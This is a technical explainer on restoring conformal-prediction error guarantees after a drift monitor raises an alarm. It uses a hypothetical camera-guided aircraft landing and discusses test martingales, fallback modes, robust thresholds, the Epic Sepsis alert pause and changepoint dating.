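# Re-establishing calibration-based guarantees after a detected distribution change

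## What a calibrated guarantee promises and what an alarm changes

A calibration-based guarantee is a limit on how often a predictive model will err by more than a stated amount. To set that amount, engineers run the model on past cases with known outcomes, measure the errors, and pick a level that future errors should exceed only at a chosen rate. The standard tool is conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that work with any model, even a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. The guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones. When a monitor reports that the data have changed, that condition has probably failed, and people who relied on the guarantee must work without it until they can establish a new one.

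In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an aircraft lands by camera. A vision model estimates its position from images of the runway. After each landing, a precise ground measurement gives the true position. The distance in metres between the estimated and true positions is that landing's *score*, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The engineers have scores from 1,000 independent landings that were not used to train the model. These landings form the *calibration set*. A separate team has proved that the flight controller lands the aircraft safely whenever the position error is at most 1.0 m. The proof assumes this bound and does not show how often the model's error stays within it.

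### Setting the threshold

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes *split conformal prediction* as the most widely used version of the method. It splits the data into one part that trains the model and another that is used only to calibrate it. The procedure is short once the model is fixed.

1. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases.
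2. Choose a *target miss rate* α, the share of future cases whose score may exceed the threshold.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the *threshold*.
4. Claim that the next score will not exceed the threshold, except at rate α.

For the aircraft, α is 0.05, so the target *coverage*, which is one minus the miss rate, is 95%. The rank is 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, rounded up to 951. The 951st smallest error is 0.8 m, which is 0.2 m below the controller's limit.

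The choice of rank depends on one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that draws without replacement from a finite pool also satisfy it, although they are not independent. If the next landing's score and the 1,000 old ones are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore falls at or below the 951st old score with probability 951/1,001, or 95.005%.

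The 95% guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because larger errors produce a larger threshold. The number of landings limits how small α can be. With 1,000 landings, any α below 1/1,001 pushes the rank past the end of the list and makes the threshold infinite. A one-in-a-million miss rate with a finite threshold therefore requires roughly a million landings.

### Three promises that sound alike

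The 95% above is an *average guarantee*. It averages over both which 1,000 landings entered the calibration set and how the next landing turns out. If many operators of the same aircraft each set a threshold from their own 1,000 landings, the next error would stay within the threshold 95% of the time on average across operators. Each operator's true coverage would be somewhat above or below 95%, and just under half of the operators would have a true miss rate above 5%.

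An operator who uses one threshold for every landing would rather have a guarantee about that particular threshold. Under a *high-confidence guarantee*, the threshold in use has a miss rate of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. This requires setting the threshold at a higher rank. With δ at 10%, the formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give selects the 960th smallest landing error instead of the 951st. The landings must also be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Exchangeable scores can depend on one another so heavily that even a large sample does not settle near the true distribution. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, consider the distinction between average and high-confidence guarantees most relevant where a team collects one reference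 set and reuses it for many decisions. The aircraft's 0.8 m threshold is reused in this way but has only the average guarantee.

The third promise is about a finished period, for example, that about 5% of all landings between January and June were misses. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced *adaptive conformal inference*, which is designed to meet this promise by adjusting a working miss-rate setting α_t after every case. The rule is α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss raises the next threshold and a hit lowers it slightly, which drives the running share of misses toward α.

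Gibbs and Candès prove, without any assumption about the data, that after T cases the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT), where α₁ is the starting setting and γ is the step size. For an aircraft, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With α₁ = 0.05 and the step size of 0.005 from their experiments, the limit is 191/T, which is 19 percentage points after 1,000 landings and takes 19,100 landings to fall to one point. The average miss rate can also be close to α even when some of the bounds are useless. Once α_t drops below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, giving a bound that can't be violated but is no use to a controller. A run of such bounds will offset a cluster of misses in the average. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a close relative of the rule, run with a constant step size, swings forever between covering nearly everything and covering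 nearly nothing, even on stable data.

### Kinds of change

Statisticians sort changes by which part of the relation between input (the image) and outcome (the true position) stays put.

Under *covariate shift*, the frequency of different inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. When the airline adds a foggy airport, foggy images become more common, but a given foggy image implies the same thing about position as before. The overall miss rate can still rise because the model was always worse in fog and a larger share of its inputs are now foggy.

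In *label shift*, by contrast, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. This happens, for instance, when a new approach procedure brings the aircraft in left of the centre line more often.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and output. For example, if a mechanic knocks the camera mount, the same image now corresponds to a different position. The old scores then reflect the camera's previous alignment, whereas under the other two kinds of change they may still be useful.

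### How a monitor raises an alarm

Many recent monitors use a *test martingale*, which is the running wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at each landing against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The gambler can only place bets that have no expected profit if the hypothesis is true, so sustained growth in wealth is evidence against that hypothesis.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple example of a bet. Each new landing gets a p-value p, the share of landings so far (including the new one) with an error at least as large. The bet multiplies the wealth by (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), for a fixed λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, an error at the edge of the worst 5% multiplies the wealth by 1.6, an error in the middle of the ranking leaves it unchanged, and an error near the bottom multiplies it by about 0.4. Under exchangeability p averages about one half, so the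 average factor is about 1. One bad landing has little effect on the total, but eleven in a row with p = 0.1 raise it from 1 to above 100.

*Ville's inequality*, a result from 1939, bounds by 1/c the probability that a gambler restricted to such bets *ever* reaches a wealth of c. An operator who raises the alarm at a wealth of 100 accepts at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the entire life of the monitor, as Hennhöfer and colleagues explain. This guarantee is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the monitor after each landing and stop whenever she likes. Classical change detection generally offers a weaker guarantee, a long average time until the first false alarm, under which a false alarm may still be certain to happen eventually.

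The inequality requires every bet to be fair given everything that came before. If the monitor ranks each landing among all earlier ones, the p-values are independent under exchangeability and the proof holds. After a change, though, the new landings join the comparison pool, so later ones look less unusual. Both *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) and Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe this weakness. Ranking every landing against the same original 1,000 avoids it but makes the p-values dependent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also ranks against a fixed set, so it presents its false-alarm rates as measurements on test streams, without a proved anytime bound.

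Liu and colleagues keep the fixed reference set and repair the proof with a method from earlier work, which deducts from every bet an amount based on the possible sampling error in the reference data. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the error estimate, the simplest version of this deduction cancels the expected gain from any shift in the average rank smaller than about 4 percentage points. If 4% of landings begin to show gross errors, the average rank moves by only 2 points, but the miss rate rises from 5% to nearly 9%. A gambler who bets on the average rank expects to lose money on that change, so the alarm may never sound.

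### From the changepoint to a new guarantee

The guarantee passes through four states. It is *in force* from calibration until the *changepoint*, the unknown moment when the distribution changes. From then until the alarm it is *already false but not yet noticed*, and the aircraft keeps relying on the 0.8 m and 5% figures to land, though they are no longer justified. (A change could make landings easier and leave the true miss rate under 5%, but nobody would have grounds to claim it.) The *alarm* starts the *suspension*, which lasts until a new guarantee is in force. The guarantee is then *restored*, and a new *epoch* begins, the period of operation between one recalibration and the next.

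Better engineering can shorten the time a change goes unnoticed but cannot eliminate it, and that time tends to be longest after a long quiet period. A gambler who keeps betting while nothing is wrong slowly goes broke. With the λ = 0.8 bet, 1,000 uneventful landings typically shrink the wealth to around 10⁻³⁸, and raising an alarm then takes more than 200 bad landings instead of the eleven needed at the start. Liu and colleagues show that for every constant nonzero bet, the delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. They instead divide the initial stake among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. In their experiments, this method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales after 4,000 to 8,000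 quiet samples. They also prove that no monitor with an anytime false-alarm bound can do better than logarithmic growth across all possible change times, even if it knows both distributions in advance.

An alarm is evidence that the data differ from the reference. Ville's inequality bounds how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but the probability that a given alarm reflects a real change also depends on how common real changes are. A wealth of 100 therefore does not mean a 99% probability that something changed. The alarm also does not show when the change happened, because the wealth may have been growing for a long time.

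An alarm also doesn't identify the kind of change. Fog, a new approach procedure and a knocked camera can all push the same ranks upward. The model itself may also be the source. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines learners that adapt during use and produce the monitored scores, so their own adaptation undermines the exchangeability premise.

Whether an alarm means that errors have grown depends on what the monitor tracks. Operators often cannot wait for true outcomes, so many monitors track the inputs or a quantity such as the model's confidence. These monitors can raise an alarm over new runway paint that doesn't make the position estimates worse. Even a monitor that tracks errors tests for any difference its bets can detect, which may not be a higher miss rate. A monitor can instead test for harm directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025)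 tests the hypothesis that the expected loss stays below a set limit, and Ville's inequality bounds the chance of an alarm while that is true. Such a monitor does not respond to harmless changes, but it needs true outcomes to compute the loss.

An alarm also does not show whether the change will last. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) presented betting monitors as a way to detect when the data have changed and the algorithm needs retraining. Hennhöfer and colleagues deliberately keep the response out of their monitoring software and treat retraining or recalibration as a separate decision. Their approach is safer for the aircraft, because a week of fog can drive the wealth past 100 as quickly as a cracked lens can. A new threshold computed from the foggy week would be wrong once the sky cleared.

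## Operating safely while the guarantee is suspended

Finding the cause of an alarm may take days, but the operator has to decide immediately how the aircraft will land in the meantime. She needs a *fallback mode*, a way of operating whose safety does not depend on the suspended guarantee. The table lists the main options, each with its own assumption, from least to most disruptive.

| Response | For the aircraft | What it assumes | What it costs |
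|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the threshold | Keep landing by camera with a larger error bound | Someone can limit the size of the change in advance | Margin to the controller's 1.0 m limit |
| Restrict conditions or speed | Land by camera only in clear daylight and light wind | The change spares the permitted conditions, or the controller tolerates larger errors in them | Delays and cancelled flights |
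| Hand over | A pilot or a radio-guided autopilot lands | The replacement is available and can land safely from wherever it takes over | Staff, equipment and often performance |
| Stop | Keep the aircraft on the ground | The aircraft can reach a safe state without the camera | The whole service |

Less disruptive responses require more knowledge of the change, when the operator knows least about it. A rule against landing in fog won't help if the cause is a knocked camera mount. Even if fog is the cause, the original 95% guarantee doesn't carry over to clear days, because it was an average over all weather. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Validation* that such coverage need not hold for a particular kind of input. Clear-weather landings need a threshold computed from clear-weather landings. Restricting wind or speed can also help by letting the controller tolerate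 larger errors, but someone then has to prove the new error limit.

Stopping is a safe response only if there is a safe place to stop. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision fails over a city. If the drone lands where it is, it may come down on a road. An aircraft on final approach can't stop where it is either, and must climb away and land by some other means.

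### Enlarging the threshold

*Robust conformal prediction* sets the threshold for the worst distribution within a stated distance of the old one. The simplest distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions of old and new landing errors differ by at most ρ = 0.02 in total variation, a threshold that 3% of the old errors exceed has a miss rate of at most 5% under the new distribution.

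The engineers replace 1 − α with 1 − α + ρ and take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉. For the aircraft with ρ = 0.02, this is 1,001 × 0.97 = 970.97, rounded up to 971, where the original threshold used rank 951. If the 971st smallest error is 0.9 m, the controller can still operate with that bound. With ρ = 0.04 the rank is 991, and if that error is 1.2 m, the bound is valid but the controller's safety proof no longer applies.

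At ρ = 0.05, the rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so the threshold is infinite however much data is collected. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* that, under total variation, the threshold is always infinite once the permitted shift reaches the target miss rate. Below that limit, larger shifts need more calibration cases. A 5% target miss rate needs at least 19 cases with no shift, 99 with ρ = 0.04 and 999 with ρ = 0.049.

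Cauchois and colleagues developed the general method for a family of distances called *f-divergences*. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages f over the ratio of new to old probabilities:

D_f(P‖P₀) = ∫ f(dP/dP₀) dP₀

Here P₀ is the old distribution and P the new one. The set of all P with D_f(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ is the *divergence ball*. Searching it for the worst distribution sounds difficult, but the only thing that matters about an error is whether it falls within the threshold, so the problem reduces to one with two outcomes. If a threshold covers a share c of the old errors, its lowest possible coverage anywhere in the ball is

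g(c) = the smallest z in [0, 1] with c·f(z/c) + (1 − c)·f((1 − z)/(1 − c)) ≤ ρ.

The engineers then find the largest c for which g(c) is at most 1 − α, written g⁻¹(1 − α), and take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)·g⁻¹(1 − α)⌉. This gives an average guarantee for every distribution in the ball, as long as the old scores are independent draws and the new case is independent of them.

Total variation has f(t) = ½|t − 1| and g(c) = max(0, c − ρ), which leads to the simple rule above. The chi-square divergence has f(t) = ½(t − 1)² and g(c) = c − √(2ρc(1 − c)), or zero if that is negative. With ρ = 0.01, it selects the 974th landing error. The same ρ therefore represents a different amount of shift under each distance. With enough data, the chi-square threshold stays finite for any ρ, but only because the ball excludes errors that were impossible before. If a knocked mount produces 3 m errors that could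 not occur with the old alignment, the new distribution lies outside every chi-square ball.

Zhao and colleagues tested the total variation version on *runtime verification*, predicting during a run whether the system will meet its specification. In a deliberately simple example, they predicted whether a simulated F-16 would stay above 60 feet. The standard deviation of the noise in its height was 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. They set ρ to 0.142 and ran the experiment 50 times, with 100 test flights each time. When they applied the method directly to the specification, only the enlarged threshold reached the 80% coverage target.

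They also simulated a robot arm that picks up a box. Moving the range of the box's starting positions by 1 cm along each horizontal axis produced an estimated shift of 0.051 for the direct method. This was manageable with their target miss rate of 20%, but would make the threshold infinite with the aircraft's 5% target.

The main difficulty is that the method needs ρ in advance. To validate their algorithms, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from hundreds of runs drawn from both the old and the new distribution. An operator who had that many landings from the new distribution could recalibrate instead. At the alarm she has few or none, and the monitor's wealth does not measure the size of the change. Gibbs and Candès likewise observe that the setting of Cauchois and colleagues contains no data for estimating the shift.

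Cauchois and colleagues offer a heuristic for choosing ρ. They search the calibration data for sizeable groups of inputs with poor coverage, raise the threshold until it covers such groups at the target rate, and take the corresponding ρ. For the aircraft, this might mean covering 95% of landings at dusk. The heuristic is reasonable if the future is a new mixture of familiar conditions, but it gives no reason to expect protection from a camera fault that never occurred during calibration.

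Operating rules can sometimes provide a firmer limit. If the airline limits a newly foggy airport to 2% of all landings, and nothing else has changed, then ρ = 0.02 is valid however badly the camera performs there. The resulting guarantee is still an average over all landings, so every landing at the foggy airport could be a miss.

If the true shift is larger than ρ, coverage falls below the target gradually. A threshold at the aircraft's 971st error covers about 97% of the old distribution, so a total variation shift of 0.06 would leave coverage of at least 91%. A modest error in ρ is therefore tolerable, but a knocked mount can affect every landing and shift the distribution much further.

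A single distance also does not distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between input and outcome. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates the two to make prediction sets more efficient, but the alarm alone does not identify which kind of change has occurred. Enlarging the prediction sets is most defensible when a physical or operational limit on the change exists independently of the alarm.

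### Keeping a recovery plan available

Handing over and stopping require advance preparation, because the vehicle has to be able to reach safety from wherever it is. Sinha and colleagues' Fallback-Safe MPC method builds this preparation into normal operation. In MPC (*model predictive control*), a controller plans several moves ahead, makes only the first, and then plans again.

The method assumes that camera estimates can become arbitrarily bad, but that a *fallback measurement* such as wheel speed stays accurate. This measurement alone doesn't reveal the vehicle's full state. The designers choose a *perception error set*, the camera errors that the controller must tolerate in normal operation. They also choose a *recovery set*, safe states in which a simple policy can keep the vehicle using only the fallback measurement. For a taxiing aircraft, the recovery set is standing still on the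 runway, and the policy is to keep braking.

The controller repeats the following steps:

1. It computes a normal plan from the camera estimate.
2. It computes a recovery plan that uses only the fallback measurement. This plan must keep the vehicle safe and bring it into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every permitted camera error and every disturbance within known limits.
3. It requires both plans to start with the same move, and makes that move.
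4. If the monitor triggers at the next step, it follows the rest of the recovery plan and then the recovery policy. Otherwise, it plans again.

Because the two plans share a first move, the vehicle is still on its recovery plan after making that move, and it can follow the rest of the plan even if the camera has just failed. This also means the planner will not run out of recovery plans, since the rest of the old plan followed by the recovery policy is a valid plan for the next step. Sinha and colleagues prove that if a recovery plan exists at the start, and camera errors stay within the permitted set until the monitor triggers, the vehicle never violates its safety limits, no matter how bad the camera becomes afterwards.

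The drawback is that the vehicle must sometimes slow down or wait during normal operation. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The planner slowed the drone on the near side until it found a recovery plan that ended on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing place only after the drone's vision failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road. Both results assume a perfect monitor.

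A real monitor cannot see the true camera error, so it relies on an *anomaly score*, a number meant to be high when the camera estimate is untrustworthy. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how high a score should trigger the fallback. They make independent trial runs with known true positions and record the anomaly score when the camera error first leaves the permitted set in each run. For a chosen risk tolerance r, the monitor triggers the fallback unless the current score falls in roughly the lowest fraction r of the recorded scores.

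If the next fault comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The monitor therefore fails to trigger in time with probability at most r + 1/(m + 1). Recording only the first fault in each run keeps the recorded faults independent, since successive images within a run depend on one another.

The end-to-end theorem combines the planner and the monitor:

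P(the whole run stays within its safety limits) ≥ 1 − r − 1/(m + 1) − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the data at the first fault in the trials and in operation. When it is zero, a total risk of 5% requires more than 19 recorded faults, because with fewer the monitor would have to trigger all the time. Trials without faults do not count toward this number.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. Its perception network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

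The main test used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs. Each run had a one-in-three chance of developing darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow. The permitted camera errors were 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score came from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. The rate of undetected faults stayed within the bound at every risk tolerance tested, and false triggers were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. With a 10% tolerance, no aircraft violated its safety limits. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have failed without it; the other stops were unnecessary.

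### When the change also affects the trigger

The 900 test runs drew their weather from the same distribution as the 100 calibration runs. The theorem has the same condition, since its TV term is zero if the environment distribution stays fixed between calibration and operation and the trials use the same planner with a supervisor that knows the true error. This is an improvement over requiring operation to resemble the clear mornings on which the network trained. But an alarm about a changed distribution casts doubt on whether the environment distribution has stayed fixed, so the guarantee on the trigger may need suspending as well.

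The guarantee still holds if storms become twice as common but their mix stays the same, because faults become more frequent without looking any different when they occur. A knocked camera mount is much worse. The images may look ordinary, so the autoencoder rebuilds them well and the anomaly score stays low while the position estimate is wrong. A monitor calibrated on faults from rain and darkness may never trigger. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the total variation term tightly without further assumptions. A value of 0.3 would reduce a 90% safety guarantee to 60%, and a value of 0.9 would reduce it to zero.

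The planning half of the method does not depend on the calibration data, so an operator who distrusts the trigger can send the vehicle into its fallback as soon as the change alarm sounds, without waiting for the anomaly score to rise. Sinha and colleagues mention a monitor that always triggers as a trivial way to be safe that is useless in normal operation, but it makes sense while the guarantee is suspended.

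Even this has a weakness if the alarm comes mid-run. The proof requires camera errors to stay within the permitted set until the trigger, but the alarm usually comes some time after the changepoint, so the last recovery plan may start from a false position. The landing monitor in the running example has an advantage because it updates after each landing, when the aircraft is on the ground, so the airline can act on the alarm before the next departure.

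### Fallbacks that fail with the system

A fallback must not depend on the assumption the alarm has put in doubt. This rule is easy to break when the fallback looks like a different system. Suppose the airline replaces the neural network with a simpler program that finds the runway edges in the image. The program is easier to inspect, but it uses the same camera. If the camera mount has moved, both programs give a wrong position. A remote pilot landing the aircraft from the same video feed has the same problem.

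Sinha and colleagues avoid this in their taxiing experiment by braking using wheel speed, which is measured without the camera. Their proof assumes that this measurement is always accurate. An aircraft in flight would need an equivalent source, such as a radio landing beam, and its engineers would have to check that the beam, its power supply and its software do not share the camera's fault.

A fallback can also fail because too many vehicles need it at once. If each aircraft in a fleet of 200 independently has a 1% chance of needing a remote pilot on a given day, eight pilots are enough on all but about one day in 4,000. Regional fog or a faulty software update makes these events dependent. All 200 aircraft may then need a pilot on the same morning, leaving 192 without one. A safety proof for one vehicle does not cover this case. Planning for it means comparing the number of pilots, diversion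 airports and parking places with the demand from the whole fleet, because a single change can affect every aircraft that runs the same model.

### A documented suspension

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported receiving too many. Nothing in this case depended on a conformal guarantee.

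*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alert numbers across four health systems, including Michigan's. From three weeks before the first local COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. But daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

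These figures support the nurses' reports of more alerts, but they do not show that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. A shift that degraded the model is another possible cause. The pause was defensible either way, since even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

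Michigan could switch the alerts off quickly because the model only advised clinicians. The fallback was for staff to recognise sepsis without it, but the pandemic that had raised the number of alerts was also straining that fallback, which shows how one cause can burden a system and its replacement at the same time.

### How the fallback changes the data

Any fallback more disruptive than a larger threshold also changes the images the camera collects. If the airline lands only on clear days, it collects no foggy images. If pilots take over, they fly different approach paths, so the camera views the runway from different angles. If the fleet stops, there are no new scores. Sinha and colleagues account for this effect in their theory by letting the distribution of runs depend on the controller as well as the environment.

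A monitor that keeps running during the fallback may detect a change that the fallback itself caused. Scores collected during the fallback are also a biased sample for calibrating ordinary camera landings. If the airline has stopped flying in fog, the absence of alarms is not evidence that the camera can handle fog again, so it cannot by itself justify leaving the fallback.

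## Finding out what changed and which data are still usable

While the aircraft is in its fallback mode, the engineers can respond to the alarm in four ways. They can dismiss it and return to the old threshold, reweight the old landing errors to match the new conditions, recalibrate by setting a new threshold from new landings, or retrain the vision model. The right choice depends on whether the same image still implies the same position and on when the change happened, since landings before and after it took place under different conditions.

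Recalibrating on new landings is enough to restore a 95% guarantee, however poor the model, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. If the new threshold is above the controller's 1.0 m limit, the airline has to improve the model, for example by retraining it, or repair the camera.

### Deciding when to retrain

The retraining scheme in *Retrain or not retrain* has four steps:

1. Split the training data into three parts.
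2. For each part, train a copy of the model on the other two.
3. Run a test martingale on that copy's errors, first over the held-out part in random order and then over new cases as they arrive.
4. Retrain when two of the three martingales reach 100.

The copies are only for monitoring, and users get predictions from a model trained on all the data. If nothing changes, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The expected number that do is therefore at most 0.03, so the chance that two or more do is at most 1.5%. Because the wealth shrinks when nothing changes, the scheme adds other triggers. One is *CUSUM*, a classical statistic that measures the ratio of the current wealth to its lowest earlier value.

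The experiments used the Wine Quality dataset, which lists eleven chemical measurements and a quality score for 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. Several models trained on 3,299 of the white wines to predict quality. On other white wines, the best model's average error was about 0.45 points, and the martingales fell. On the red wines, the errors were clearly larger, and all three martingales for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) rose to around 10⁷⁰.

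How quickly a monitor detects a change depends heavily on which score it ranks. In 1,000 random repetitions, a martingale that used the signed error of the random forest needed a median of 70 red wines to reach 100, compared with 222 for one that used only the size of the error. The landing score is a distance, so it also ignores direction. A knocked camera mount shifts the position estimates to one side, so a separate monitor on the signed left-right error would probably detect it sooner.

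The fastest monitor in the wine experiment reached 100 after a median of 29 red wines. It ranked each wine by its chemical distance from the nearest wine in the training data, without using quality. It would have raised the same alarm even if the model had predicted red wines perfectly, so its alarm is not a reason to retrain. An alarm from the error monitor is a better reason, but the new wines may be of a type that the model always predicted badly, in which case the old errors may still be usable.

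### Separating changed inputs from a changed relation

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors in parallel to try to distinguish cases like a foggy new airport from cases like a knocked camera. The *input monitor* ranks each new image by its distance from the nearest training image and ignores position errors. The *error monitor* ranks the position errors, but once the inputs have changed, it compares them with reweighted old errors.

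Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 calibration landings were in fog, and that fog now accounts for 40% of landings. Each old foggy landing then counts four times, and each old clear landing counts two thirds. Suppose a new foggy landing has an error that only 30 old landings matched or exceeded, 20 of them in fog. Its p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.03, without weights and about 0.09 with them, because large errors are less surprising when fog is common. If the weights are right and a foggy image still implies the same position as before, the weighted p-values again average one half. The imaginary gambler then can't expect to profit, so the error monitor tends not to raise an alarm when only the weather changes.

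When the input monitor passes a set level, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It converts the classifier's output into weights and updates them as cases arrive, so nobody needs to supply the weights in advance. The error monitor therefore tests together whether the relation between image and position is unchanged and whether the estimated weights are accurate. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false, and the input monitor helps to decide which. The table shows how the two monitors combine, and its last column gives a reasonable response for the airline.

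| Input monitor | Error monitor | Likely diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change that matters to either monitor | Consider dismissing an alarm from another source |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift | Reweight the old errors |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too large for the weights to correct | Collect landings in the new conditions |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift | Inspect the camera, then recalibrate or retrain |

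Prinster and colleagues tested the mild case on data from a US survey of medical expenditure. They fed the monitors 3,000 cases in sequence, shifted the mix of inputs after the 500th, and repeated the experiment 200 times. The shift was harmless, and the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose, but a standard martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted version kept coverage at its 90% target with narrower prediction intervals, and its average wealth stayed below the alarm level.

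Another experiment varied the severity of the shift, using small photographs with artificially altered brightness. With the mildest alteration and more than half of the photographs unaltered, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. With a medium alteration and 40% unaltered, the weighted martingale grew but stayed below its alarm threshold. It raised an alarm with the strongest alteration and 30% unaltered. These results are averages over only five runs.

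The weighted martingale detected concept shifts sooner than an earlier betting method that tests the miss rate directly, with both methods limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On the medical data, the weighted martingale took an average of 116 cases to detect the change and the earlier method took 537. The figures were 190 and 603 on bicycle rentals, and 173 and 803 on measurements of superconductors. The weighting added almost no delay, as a standard martingale needed 115 cases on the medical data. The earlier method has a narrower purpose, though, since it responds only to a higher miss rate.

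In the diagnostic tests, the average paths of both monitors matched the table for a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift. But averages do not show how often a single alarm would lead to the wrong diagnosis. A slow input monitor looks the same as one with nothing to detect, so an early alarm from the error monitor can be mistaken for concept shift. If the airline adds a foggy airport in the same week that a mechanic knocks the mount, both monitors raise an alarm and the table points to the fog, so the engineers might collect new foggy landings without checking the camera. Maintenance records and a test of the camera against a fixed target can identify causes that the monitors miss or confuse.

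The false-alarm limit of WATCH is also less exact than it looks, because the software saves computation by keeping the calibration set fixed once weighting begins. Any fixed reference set makes the p-values dependent on one another, and the proof directly covers only the first p-value. Prinster and colleagues point out that using a fresh calibration set for every new case would close this gap. So would a set large enough to match the true error distribution exactly, but 1,000 landings only approximate it.

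They also had to correct the theorem behind the method. Early versions of the paper omitted a condition they call *bag sufficiency*, under which a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They give a three-case counterexample in which, without this condition, a gambler can earn 8.3% on an average bet even though the hypothesis being tested is true. Independent landings satisfy the condition, so the correction does not affect their experiments. It could matter to an airline that tightens its wind limits after each bad landing, because the next landing then depends on the most recent one.

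### Dating the change

Once the engineers know what kind of change they face, they still have to decide which landings came before it and which came after. Suppose a mechanic knocks the camera mount after the 300th landing since calibration, making landing 301 the changepoint. A CUSUM monitor raises the alarm after landing 340, and the engineers have to work back from that alarm to find the changepoint.

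*Retrain or not retrain* closes with this problem and suggests running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a change. In the example, the martingale would start at landing 340 and pass landing 300 without an immediate alarm, because it needs evidence from a number of older landings. Engineers who kept every landing it had passed would therefore include some from before the mount moved.

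Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, give a method with a proven error rate. It produces a *confidence set*, a set of dates that contains the true changepoint with at least a stated probability. The procedure tests every possible date:

1. Take each landing t, from the second up to the alarm, as a candidate for the changepoint.
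2. Run forward from t. Rank each landing's error among the landings from t up to that point, and bet on the resulting p-values. If t is the changepoint, all of these landings come after the change and their order carries no information, so sustained growth in wealth is unlikely. If t is too early, the run begins with old landings and then reaches new ones that stand out. For candidate 250, the run covers 51 landings with the old alignment and then 40 with the new one.
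3. Run backward from t − 1 in the same way. If t is the changepoint, all of these landings come before the change. If t is too late, the run begins with new landings and then reaches old ones. For candidate 330, it passes 29 landings with the new alignment before it reaches landing 300.
4. Reject t if the wealth in either run ever exceeds 1/(α·r_t), where α is the error rate allowed for each run and r_t corrects for the timing of the alarm.
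5. Keep all the dates that remain.

The forward runs eliminate dates that are too early, leaving a *lower confidence set*, and the backward runs eliminate dates that are too late, leaving an *upper confidence set*. With α at 5% for each, the dates that appear in both sets include the true changepoint with probability at least 90%, provided the alarm came after a real change.

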